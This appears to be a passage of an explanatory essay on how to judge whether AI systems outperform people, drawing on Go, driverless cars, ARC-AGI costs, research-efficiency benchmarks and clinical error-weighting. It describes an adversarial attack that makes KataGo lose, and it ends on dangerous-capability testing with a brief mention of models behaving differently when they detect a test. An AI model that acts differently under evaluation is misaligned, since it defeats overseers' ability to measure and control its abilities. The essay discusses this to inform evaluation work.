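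Tseng and colleagues also tried replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design related to the one behind chatbots. The resulting program played at a professional level but still lost to the ring. KataGo itself has since adopted transformer networks, and AI Sensei, a company that uses them to analyse games, says they make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. That is evidence of stronger ordinary play, but it doesn't show that KataGo can now defend against the ring.

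One of the goals Tseng and colleagues set for a Go program comes close to defining this view. They call a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not. The versions of KataGo they tested fail that standard, even though they would beat any human professional in a normal match. Whether KataGo outperforms people at Go therefore depends on whether the task is to beat opponents who play normally or to beat anyone, including people who have studied its flaws.

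Computers can meet the stricter standard in some games. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* recounts how PsOpti, an early poker program from the University of Alberta, lost to the professional Gautam Rao, who exploited its inability to adapt to an opponent. In 2015, researchers at the same university produced Cepheus, which plays a two-player form of poker so close to perfectly that no opponent could expect to make a meaningful profit against it. They could establish this by calculation because the game is small enough to analyse completely. Go and most professional work are far too large to analyse this way.

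### Driverless cars

Driving is one of the few tasks for which there is a lot of data on rare and severe errors by both machines and people. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Its figures up to September 2025 cover 127 million driverless miles. Per mile, Waymo's cars were in about 80% fewer crashes that injured anyone, about 80% fewer that set off an airbag, and about 90% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death than the estimates for human drivers.

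In Waymo's figures, its cars' lead over human drivers does not shrink as crashes become more serious. Someone who distrusts averages might expect it to, because a machine could avoid minor crashes but occasionally cause disastrous ones. The figures count all crashes, including those Waymo's cars did not cause. But the figure for serious crashes is based on only a handful of events, so it is much less precise than the figure for injuries of any kind. Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison over the distance the figures cover.

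The human baseline here is the average of everyone on the road, including drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A claim to outperform "all humans" needs a tougher comparison. In 2022, Waymo's researchers published simulations of real fatal crashes in which they replaced one of the drivers with either Waymo's software or a model of an ideal human who is always sober and attentive. When the replaced driver was the one reacting to someone else's mistake, the ideal human avoided 62.5% of the collisions and the software avoided 75%. That lead is much smaller than the one over the average driver, and it comes from the company's own simulation.

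A system with good crash statistics can also fail in ways that seem strange to people. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 incidents, some of them after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. Someone who thinks a system must not fail where a competent person would succeed could reasonably regard this as disqualifying. But surveys of American school-bus drivers suggest that human motorists also pass stopped buses illegally, tens of millions of times a year. A fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses each kind of driver encountered.

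### How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

Proving that a severe failure is rare takes a great deal of testing. Suppose a system fails with probability *q* on each independent trial. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *q*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *q*, a tester needs enough flawless trials that this probability falls to 5%:

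*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*) ≈ 3/*q*

A system must complete about 30,000 trials without failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000. If it fails once, it needs about 47,000 trials. Most AI tests are much smaller. Even if MAI-DxO had made no dangerous errors on its 304 difficult cases, the result could only have ruled out a rate above about 1%.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no more deadly, a company would have needed to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That is more than twice the distance covered by Waymo's figures up to September 2025.

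The trials also have to be independent and resemble the cases the system will handle in use. Asking 300 questions 100 times each produces 30,000 answers, but those answers are little evidence of how the system performs on other questions. And if a company updates its software every few weeks, much of the evidence it has gathered is about versions that nobody uses any more.

Actively looking for failures can be much quicker. KataGo played an enormous number of games against itself without exposing its weakness, but an attacker designed to find one did so with a fraction of the computing power. Such a search can prove that a failure exists, but it can't show how often the failure would happen in normal use. If the search finds nothing, there is no simple formula for how reassured to be.

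Comparing an AI with people also requires a human failure rate, which is often harder to measure. If a doctor needs 20 minutes for each of 30,000 cases, measuring the human rate would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. For many professions, nobody knows how often competent people make the errors that would disqualify an AI.

### Holding people to the same standard

People also occasionally fail badly. Playing the program Deep Fritz in 2006, the world chess champion, Vladimir Kramnik, overlooked a threat of checkmate on the next move. Most club players would have spotted it, but nobody concluded that they were better at chess than he was. If a single failure that others would have avoided disqualified a system, then by the same standard hardly any person could be said to outperform another. The view is workable only if AI and people are compared on how often they fail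 under the same conditions.

Researchers rarely measure people's reliability in this way. For example, Faisal reports that the people who checked the questions for Humanity's First Exam were right 90.8% of the time on a single attempt, well below the leading models' 96% to 98%. This figure probably overstates people's accuracy, because the team kept an original question only if at least three of four people had answered it correctly. If a person had a 90.8% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, they would get all 16 in a family right only about 21% of the time. People's mistakes surely cluster as the models' do, so their true score would be higher than 21%, but it could easily be below 86%.

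SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions about everyday situations, was meant to show where ordinary people still did better than AI. Nine people averaged 83.7%. The website has since crossed out its statement that this average beat every model.

Researchers who have tested people repeatedly have often found them inconsistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on using AI to conduct exams, reviews evidence on human examiners going back to 1912. In one study, 28 graders marked computing assignments using the same marking scheme and showed almost no agreement. They were also inconsistent when they marked the same work again. In a British medical exam, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) asked people again about some everyday reasoning questions they had got wrong. Their second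 answers were moderately consistent with their first, which suggests that some of their mistakes were stable misunderstandings and others were closer to chance.

The reply works less well against the evidence from Go. People have never faced an equivalent test, because nobody can freeze a human champion and practise against the copy thousands of times. But the ring does not work on ordinary human players, and a person who lost to it once would watch for it in the next game. KataGo, as its users run it, will keep losing to the ring until someone retrains the program. An equal test would have to let both sides learn between games, and the AI might then do worse by comparison.

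A test of one system against one person also can't show whether mistakes would be repeated across many pharmacies. Pharmacists make different mistakes, so a second pharmacist will catch many of the errors that the first one misses. Copies of a single AI tend to share weaknesses. If every pharmacy in a country used the same system, a forger who found a way to fool it could use the method everywhere on the same day. An AI could therefore have a lower failure rate than the average pharmacist and still expose the country to a widespread failure that thousands of separate people would be very unlikely to produce.

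## The view that time and cost must be counted

Average scores and failure rates leave out how much time and money went into the work, and some people think neither number means much without that information. A determined amateur with a month and a good library could probably answer a hard medical question better than a specialist with one minute, but nobody would call the amateur the better doctor. People usually account for time and cost when they compare each other. Exams have time limits, chess players use clocks, and homeowners ask for a price before choosing a builder.

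Time and cost matter even more with AI, because users can often get a better answer from the same system by spending more time or money. A language model can reason for longer, or attempt a problem hundreds of times and choose among the results. Its score therefore depends partly on its budget, which published results often leave out, as GDPval's headline win rates do.

### Comparing scores at every budget

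One way to include cost is to give both sides the same budget and ask which does better work. Another is to set a standard of quality and ask which side reaches it faster or more cheaply. METR (2026) derives both comparisons from a pair of curves. Let *A*(*x*) be the score an AI reaches when it spends *x*, and *H*(*x*) the score a person reaches for the same amount. At a fixed budget, the margin is

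*A*(*x*) − *H*(*x*)

At a fixed score, the margin is the ratio *b*/*a*, where *b* is the least the person must spend to reach that score and *a* is the least the AI must spend. A ratio of 5 means the person must spend five times as much as the AI.

The result can depend on the budget or the score that someone chooses. Suppose an AI and an accountant look for errors in a company's books:

| Budget | Errors the AI finds | Errors the accountant finds |
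|---|---|---|
| $10 | 60% | 1% |
| $100 | 70% | 10% |
| $1,000 | 75% | 75% |
| $10,000 | 77% | 95% |

The AI leads by 60 points on a budget of $100, but the accountant leads by 18 points when the budget is $10,000. A company that needs to find 95% of its errors has to hire the accountant, since even $10,000 of AI work falls well short of that. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which the two curves cross, which is $1,000 here.

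Which part of the table matters depends on how much the work is worth. If each percentage point of errors found saves the company $50, it does best by spending $100 on the AI, for a net gain of $3,400. If each point saves $1,000, it does best by spending $10,000 on the accountant, for a net gain of $85,000, compared with at most $74,000 from the AI.

METR explains why such curves might cross by comparing the work to picking apples. An AI may quickly collect every apple within its reach, while a person is slower but can climb the tree. The AI has more apples at first, and the person has more in the end. This also explains why spending $2,000 on an AI instead of $1,000 doesn't always produce twice as much good work, since a second run of the same AI reaches for the same apples as the first.

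METR had found a similar crossing in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in AI research engineering, such as making a piece of code run faster. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The AI agents could divide their time among several short attempts and keep the best result. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Whether AI outperformed the experts therefore depended on how much time both were given.

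METR still found crossings in July 2026, with much newer agents than those of 2024. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. Two regular contributors told METR how long their improvements had taken, which implied about 16 hours of work, or $2,400, for each further 1% gain in speed. METR then set AI agents to work on the record from March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, depending on the model. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured them again, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. These horizons are rough because the estimate of human cost is rough.

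If an AI outperforms humans at every budget, as chess engines do, the curves never cross and the expenditure horizon is undefined. The cost ratio still applies. METR expects more tasks to reach this point as agents improve.

### What o3's score on ARC-AGI cost

The best-known high score at a high price came in December 2024, when a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on 100 private puzzles from ARC-AGI, a visual test run by the organisation ARC Prize. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The model made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and produced about 57 million tokens (fragments of words) per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Early estimates put the cost at about $3,000 a puzzle, whereas ARC Prize had paid people about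 $5.

On puzzles from the same public set, paid workers recruited online averaged about 64% and o3 scored 91.5%, so the fairest estimate of o3's lead is about 27 points. On average, o3 clearly outperformed these workers. But the 64% doesn't measure what people could do with o3's budget. For $3,000, someone could pay 600 workers $5 each to attempt the same puzzle and take the most common answer, or hire one very good puzzle-solver for days.

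At a cheaper setting, o3 made six attempts at each private puzzle and scored 75.7%. Raising the score by 12 points took about 172 times as much computing power. Even the cheaper setting cost about $26 a puzzle by ARC Prize's current estimate, five times what people charged.

The price of the expensive run is uncertain. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* noted at the time that the cheaper setting had cost $6,677 for 400 puzzles. Multiplying that cost per puzzle by 172 gives about $2,900 a puzzle for the expensive setting. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that in March 2025 ARC Prize raised its estimate to about $30,000 a puzzle, using the prices of a costlier OpenAI model. ARC Prize now uses the prices of a later model, which give $4,560. The o3 that OpenAI eventually released was a different version,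 so nobody can look up what the tested one would have cost.

Scores this high soon became much cheaper. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the private puzzles for $11.64 each. In February 2026, about 14 months after o3's result, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat people on both score and cost. It scored 98% for about 50 cents a puzzle, a tenth of what ARC Prize had paid people.

### Which costs to count

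ARC Prize's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, shows that the cost of human work is also open to argument. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9%, at a cost of about $19,000 for the whole private set. People received $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

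ARC Prize suggests that the energy a player's brain uses is a closer match to the cost of running an AI. At electricity prices, that energy costs less than a tenth of a cent per game, roughly 19,000 times less than the player's fee. For most practical purposes the fee is the better figure, because an employer has to pay it. A comparison based on energy should also count only the AI's electricity, because the price of using a model also covers chips, staff and profit.

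Spending more doesn't always produce a better score. ARC Prize also ran Astra with a simpler setup, in which the model had to decide which notes to carry forward. At maximum reasoning effort, it scored 62.7% for $26,098. With reasoning turned off, it scored 35.2% for $49,791, presumably because it wasted so many moves. Both runs cost more than the one that scored 99.9%. A published curve therefore shows how a model performed with one team's setup, and a better setup might shift the whole curve.

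Another resource is the number of moves a player makes, which shows how much trial and error they need. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. With the better setup, Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

### Efficiency in AI research

In AI research, the scarce resource is often computing power for experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models and human experts use it. They wrote eight research tasks, such as choosing the data on which to train a language model, and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

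Experts and models worked under the same conditions. Instead of writing code, they described each experiment to a separate AI agent, which ran it and reported the results. Everyone had 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip, to be used within 120 hours of elapsed time. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments, but Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand.

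The main measure is like the cost ratio *b*/*a*, but it uses computing time instead of money. If the best expert reaches a score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the model is twice as efficient. When one side finishes with a lower score, Jaffe and Sherburn use that score and find when the other side first passed it. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

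The interval is wide because the ratios for individual tasks often differ by a factor of ten or more. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the ratios with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A model that was ten times as efficient as humans on one task and half as efficient on another would get √(10 × 0.5), or about 2.2. A model with an overall ratio of 2.3 could therefore still be less efficient than humans on some tasks. The human baseline was also the best of about three people per task, which is a much weaker standard than the best researcher alive.

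Counting money makes the lead much larger. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an average expert attempt cost $9,123, mostly salary. The figure of 2.3 counts only the computing time that experiments used. A model could think for any length of time within the 120 hours, and more thinking seems to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think more between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38% and its total cost by 53%, though the rise in efficiency could be due to chance.

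AI also appears to be pulling away from people much faster if outperforming is defined by efficiency rather than by the quality of the finished work. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, relative to the experts', have doubled only about every 15 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

The tasks suited AI in some ways, since each had a clear scoring rule and gave quick feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop could be due to chance, since there were only four tasks, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their scores. Experts were also better at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest of them measured how much results varied between identical runs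 and ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did this.

### Speed and quality

Bostrom's distinction between speed and quality fits these curves well. If a speed superintelligence is *k* times as fast as a person, it reaches in one hour the score the person reaches in *k* hours:

*A*(*x*) = *H*(*k* × *x*)

In that case the person needs *k* times as long to reach any given score, so *k* describes the whole advantage. A quality superintelligence can reach scores that people could never reach in practice, however long they worked, though it might be no faster at ordinary work. *Superintelligence 5* compares its advantage to the one people have over other animals, such as dogs, which would not learn algebra even in a thousand years.

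METR notes that newer AI models seem to do familiar work at lower cost and to reach scores that earlier models would hardly have reached at any cost. Measuring only efficiency would miss much of the second improvement.

People disagreed about whether speed should count when DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which players build bases and command armies in real time. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professional players 5–0 each. Scientific American reported that critics called the matches unfair because the program had superhuman speed and precision.

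DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could act, and in one game it averaged 180 actions a minute while its professional opponent, MaNa, averaged 270, according to *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019). But many of MaNa's fastest actions were harmless switching between the same few selections early in the game, whereas AlphaStar's bursts came in battles. Korzekwa found no professional who had clearly exceeded 400 to 450 useful actions a minute in combat. In every game AlphaStar won against MaNa, it reached close to 500 or more for at least five seconds, without a misplaced click. Another analysis, cited in the LessWrong forum discussion *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, found five-second bursts above 1,000 actions a minute.

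AlphaStar also sent commands directly to the game, so it could not misclick, and it could follow events across the whole map without moving a camera. A version that had to move the camera lost to MaNa in January 2019, though it had also trained less. That summer, DeepMind tightened the speed limits and entered AlphaStar anonymously in public matches. Korzekwa estimated that it won most of its games against the top 200 players in Europe but would not have been the favourite in a rematch with the weaker of the two professionals.

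Korzekwa concluded that the original AlphaStar probably won through speed. He argued that people studying AI progress should care more about whether AI makes better decisions, since everyone already knew that computers were fast. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* disagreed, arguing that fast and accurate control is what separates professionals from amateurs.

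Whether to hold speed equal depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher who wants to know whether an AI can plan should hold it equal, since acting faster can make up for a poor plan. Someone who wants to know which side would win a cyberattack or a price war should let each side go as fast as it can, since a win through speed alone would still count.

### What falling prices change

The main objection to counting cost is that prices can change while a system stays the same. Suppose an AI reads scans as accurately as radiologists but costs $60 a scan, while they cost $50. If chips become cheaper and the AI's price falls to $30, it now counts as outperforming them, though it reads scans no differently. A pay rise for radiologists could have the same effect, and a chip shortage could reverse it. A company that wanted to keep its system below a legal threshold could charge more.

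Minor engineering changes can also lower costs. In early tests for TasteVal, letting the software reuse text it had already processed cut the cost of running the models about fivefold without changing their measured performance.

Counting hours or computing time instead of money avoids some of these problems. Opus 5.5's lead of 2.3 would be the same if chips cost twice as much. But computing time is a fair measure only when both sides use it, as they did in TasteVal. A radiologist reading a scan, for example, uses almost none. Elapsed time can be measured for any task, but it leaves out how many people or chips are working at once.

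People who would count cost can reply that cheap, fast copies are part of the danger. A million dollars buys about 220 answers at $4,560 a puzzle, but two million at 50 cents a puzzle. A hospital that needs another radiologist has to find someone with more than ten years of training, while a company can add another copy of an AI just by paying for the chips to run it. *Superintelligence 5* lists easy copying among the advantages of digital minds and adds that copies could share the same goals.

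Fraud shows how a lower price can create a new threat. An AI that persuades people to hand over their savings at the same rate as a human con artist would be a nuisance if each attempt cost $50. At a cent per attempt, criminals could use it on everyone in a country at once and steal far more than any con artist ever has. Comparing success rates alone would show no difference between the person and the AI, or between the AI at $50 and at a cent.

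Running more copies of an AI system helps with work that can be split into separate jobs, such as a million attempts at fraud, but many problems can't be split up this way. Pollock, in *Superintelligence*, quotes Bostrom's view that some problems might be solved by a higher quality of thought, and perhaps by greater speed, but not by a larger number of minds. Low prices therefore let people do more of what a system can already do, but help much less with tasks beyond its abilities.

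Counting cost can also make a dangerous system look harmless. If an AI could design a lethal virus for $10 million and no team of people could do it at all, the AI would be dangerous despite the price, because one success would be enough. New abilities also tend to be expensive at first. METR cites research showing that the price of any given level of performance falls quickly, while the best performance available stays expensive. A rule that applied only once an AI was both better and cheaper than people could therefore take effect long after the ability first appeared. On ARC-AGI, the delay would have been about 14 months.

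For many software tasks there may be no such wait. According to *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, a post on LessWrong, leading models cost about 3% as much as people on tasks of a length they complete half the time, and this share has not risen as models have improved. Failed attempts raise the cost. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*, independently of earlier attempts, the expected cost of one success is *c*/*q*, which here is about 6% of the human cost. Someone also has to check which attempts worked, and if an engineer must read each one carefully, the checking could easily cost more than the AI.

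## What to conclude when the criteria disagree

An AI can make fewer mistakes than a person and cost less, yet make more of the mistakes that matter most. Whether it outperforms the person then depends on whether people judge by averages, cost, or the worst failures. To reach a verdict, they need a rule for combining the criteria, which could require the AI to win on all of them, on at least one, or on a weighted total.

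Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients who may have a serious infection, and an AI and an expert each decide which of them to treat. Treating a healthy person is an ordinary error, and sending home an infected one is a severe one.

| | AI | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 960 | 920 |
| Ordinary errors | 32 | 76 |
| Severe errors | 8 | 4 |
| Cost per patient | $2 | $60 |

The AI makes half as many errors for a thirtieth of the price, but it sends home twice as many infected people.

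### Rules that need no weights

One side dominates the other only if it does no worse on any criterion. In the clinic, neither side dominates, because the expert makes fewer severe errors and the AI does better on everything else. Applying this rule doesn't require deciding how much each criterion matters or measuring them all in the same units. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous abilities in language models, compares models one measure at a time because its measures have units too different to add up meaningfully. These measures include hazardous knowledge and the harmfulness of a model's answers.

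The dominance rule often leaves the comparison undecided, and each extra criterion makes a clear result less likely. Someone determined to deny that an AI had outperformed people could keep adding criteria until the AI lost on one. If the rule applied to each patient separately, hardly any AI or second expert could pass it.

Stochastic dominance is easier to satisfy, because it compares how often each side reaches each level of outcome and ignores which patients are involved. Let *X* be the outcome of the AI's decision about a randomly chosen patient, and *Y* the outcome of the expert's. The AI dominates if, for every level *t*,

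P(*X* ≥ *t*) ≥ P(*Y* ≥ *t*)

and its chance is strictly higher for at least one level. The example has three levels:

| Chance of an outcome at least as good as | AI | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| a severe error | 100% | 100% |
| an ordinary error | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| a correct decision | 96.0% | 92.0% |

The expert is ahead in the second row and the AI in the third, so again neither dominates. If the AI had made 4 severe errors and 36 ordinary ones, it would have dominated, even if the expert would have treated all four people the AI sent home. The rule requires only that people agree on the order of outcomes from worst to best. Anyone who prefers better outcomes should then choose the dominant side, however bad they think a severe error is.

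A second version of the rule considers only risk-averse people, who would accept a somewhat worse average to make the worst outcomes rarer, so it gives a verdict more often. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compare AI models. The rule compares the average of each side's worst 1% of outcomes, then the worst 5%, and so on up to 100%, and the winner must be at least as good at every percentage. This requires a number for how bad each outcome is. In the clinic, the AI cannot win, because its worst 0.8% of outcomes are all severe errors, while only half of the expert's worst 0.8% are. The expert wins if a severe error is at least 11 times as bad as an ordinary one, and otherwise neither side wins.

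Nitsure and colleagues found that this way of comparing models can reveal a weakness that win rates don't show. Flan-T5, an older model, ranked sixth by average win rate but close to last by every other method they tried. A win rate doesn't measure how badly a model loses, so a few terrible answers hardly lower it.

A finding that one side does not dominate the other doesn't show that the other is better. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, compared a human continuation of each of 50 passages with five continuations from a small language model, each produced with a different method of choosing words. They combined an automatic score with blind ratings by two of the researchers, without assigning weights to any of these. None of the five methods dominated the human writing. This result only leaves open the possibility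 that someone with reasonable tastes could prefer the human text.

### How many ordinary errors one severe error is worth

The rule of lowest expected loss always gives a verdict, but it needs a weight for each kind of error. If a severe error counts *c* times as much as an ordinary one, the losses per 1,000 patients are

AI: 32 + 8*c*

Expert: 76 + 4*c*

The two losses are equal when *c* = 11. The AI has the lower loss if *c* is smaller, and the expert does if it is larger.

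The same calculation can include price. Choosing the expert over the AI prevents 4 severe errors but adds 44 ordinary ones and $58,000 in cost. That is 11 more ordinary errors and $14,500 for each severe error prevented. If an ordinary error costs the clinic $1,000, the $14,500 is equivalent to another 14.5 ordinary errors, and the break-even value of *c* rises from 11 to 25.5.

Translation researchers have had to choose such weights, because a mistranslated dose matters more than a misplaced comma. MQM, a widely used standard, recommends weights of 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared these weights with three other sets, in which a critical error counted as 9, 15 or 25. If the clinic used the ratio of the critical weight to the minor weight as its *c*, the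 AI would win at 9 and, narrowly, at 10 (112 against 116), while the expert would win at 15 and 25.

The study found that MQM's own weights produced the most stable rankings when it resampled the data, though even those rankings were not very stable. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) had also checked the stability of rankings when it tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error. Stability is useful, but it is not evidence of how bad an error is, because even a perfectly stable ranking could rest on weights that most patients would find absurd.

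Doctors can work out their own *c* from the risk at which they would start treatment. Suppose a doctor is undecided about treating a patient whose chance of infection is *p*. The expected harm of sending the patient home, *p* × *c*, must then equal the expected harm of treating unnecessarily, 1 − *p*, which gives

*c* = (1 − *p*)/*p*

A doctor whose threshold for treatment is a 5% risk of disease therefore considers an untreated disease 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, an example that *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* also uses. The break-even value of 11 corresponds to a threshold of about 8.3%, so this doctor should prefer the expert, while one who would wait until the risk was 10% should prefer the AI.

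Medical researchers often report results for a range of thresholds rather than a single one. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a paper on screening for opioid misuse, uses thresholds from 5% to 50%, which correspond to values of *c* from 19 to 1. The clinic's break-even point lies inside that range, so two sensible doctors could accept every number in the example and still disagree about whether the AI outperforms the expert.

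### What more testing can settle

More testing can establish how often each side makes each kind of error. The difference in total errors, 40 against 80, is already too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the difference in severe errors could be. If both sides had the same true rate, 12 severe errors would split at least as unevenly as 8 and 4 about 39% of the time. A test of 10,000 patients might confirm that the AI makes twice as many severe errors, or it might show that each side makes about 6 per 1,000. In the second case, the AI would stochastically dominate and nobody would need to choose *c*.

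No test can establish *c* itself. Researchers can measure what each error leads to, such as extra days in hospital or deaths, but deciding how many unnecessary treatments are as bad as one death is a value judgement. *Clinical utility and cost modelling of the phi test to triage referrals*, a study of a blood test for prostate cancer, says its weight represents "the decision-makers' beliefs". *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of radiotherapy, adds that in most applications nobody can measure the loss from a wrong decision. The break-even value is therefore the most useful thing a tester can report, because it lets readers who weigh the errors differently reach their own verdicts.

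The error counts also depend on judgement, because someone has to decide which errors are severe. *Experts, Errors, and Context* dropped MQM's "critical" category because the line between critical and major errors was likely to be highly subjective. Clear definitions and several independent raters can reduce this subjectivity.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 variants of 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. A panel of 29 doctors helped rate 4,249 possible actions by how far the benefit outweighed the harm, using the World Health Organization's definitions of severity. AI advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model.

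The team also gave the original cases to 101 general physicians and scored everyone with heavier weights for more severe errors. Physicians who could use AI did better than those who could not, but they scored below the leading AI models working alone. Weighting errors by severity therefore doesn't always favour people, although it did in the second radiology test. However, this comparison was with generalists, and the original doctors had asked for a specialist's advice on these cases.

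### A limit on severe errors

A fourth rule sets a maximum rate of severe errors and compares averages only if the AI stays within that limit. Suppose the clinic will accept up to 10 severe errors per 1,000 patients. The AI makes 8 and has the better average, so it outperforms the expert. If the clinic instead requires the AI to make no more severe errors than the expert, the AI fails, and its better average doesn't count. This rule doesn't require *c*, but choosing the limit is also a value judgement.

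*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial whose results fit this pattern. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, were the failure to guard against. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI support, which was enough for the researchers to conclude that it was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a tolerated amount. The trial is a good model for how to apply the rule, but it does not show that AI alone outperforms radiologists, because they still took part in the reading.

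The clinic's AI could not pass a test of this kind on 1,000 patients, because its true rate of severe errors could plausibly be anything from 0.6 to 6.6 times the expert's. Any law would have to decide whether the AI should fail because of that uncertainty, which is a question about the burden of proof.

A fixed limit also separates systems that hardly differ. If the limit is 10 severe errors, an AI that makes 10 passes and one that makes 11 fails, and the limit gives neither AI's developer a reason to reduce the number to 2. The limit must also cover failures to act. In Wu and colleagues' test, more than 80% of the AI models' severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, but a limit that covered only harmful recommendations would count no errors against a system that recommended nothing.

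### Judging usefulness and judging danger

A buyer has most reason to use expected loss with the price included, because a buyer wants the best result for the money and can choose a *c* to suit the work. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes a simpler measure, the expected cost of getting one correct answer from the cheapest source, human or AI. The clinic's AI costs $2 ÷ 0.96, or about $2.08, per correct answer. For an expert, *Cost-of-Pass* approximates this cost by the fee alone, here $60. The measure suits work where failures are easy to spot, but it would mislead the clinic, which learns that it sent home an infected patient only when the patient gets worse.

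A safety regulator has more reason to set a limit, because the patients who bear the errors don't receive the clinic's savings and may not share its view of *c*. A limit protects all patients equally without requiring the regulator to decide how many unnecessary treatments are as bad as one death. The regulator may also need to watch the total number of errors. For $60,000, the clinic can have the expert see 1,000 patients, with 4 severe errors, or have the AI see 30,000, with 240. The higher total might still be acceptable if nobody would otherwise have examined the other 29,000 people.

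Someone worried about dangerous abilities needs to know whether an AI can do a harmful task at all. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, AI developers decide in advance which abilities would be intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons, and then test whether a model has any of them. Outperforming humans on one criterion can be enough to raise concern, and low cost or polite responses don't offset it.

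Average performance can be a poor guide to such abilities, because an attacker can ignore the failures. Suppose an AI charges $2 for each attempt to break into a company's network and succeeds 2% of the time, while a human hacker charges $60 and succeeds 40% of the time. The hacker's success rate is 20 times as high, but $60 buys 30 attempts by the AI. If those attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%, and spending $400 raises it to about 98%.

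For this reason, people who test whether a model is dangerous try to find its best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends giving models better instructions and tools, and generating several answers and choosing the best. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that some developers, when reporting results on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, count a task as passed if the model succeeds in any of five tries. The practical reason, according to METR (2024), is that if many people use a model, some of them will try many ways to get more out of it.

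A failed search for a dangerous ability is hard to interpret unless the testers know how reliably their methods detect it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends trying the same methods on a model known to have the ability. Suppose they reveal it 90% of the time in that model, and never in models that lack it. Finding nothing in a new model then cuts the odds that it has the ability to a tenth of what they were. If the methods work only 10% of the time, finding nothing cuts the odds only to nine tenths of what they were. The result is even weaker evidence if the new model behaves differently when it detects a test.

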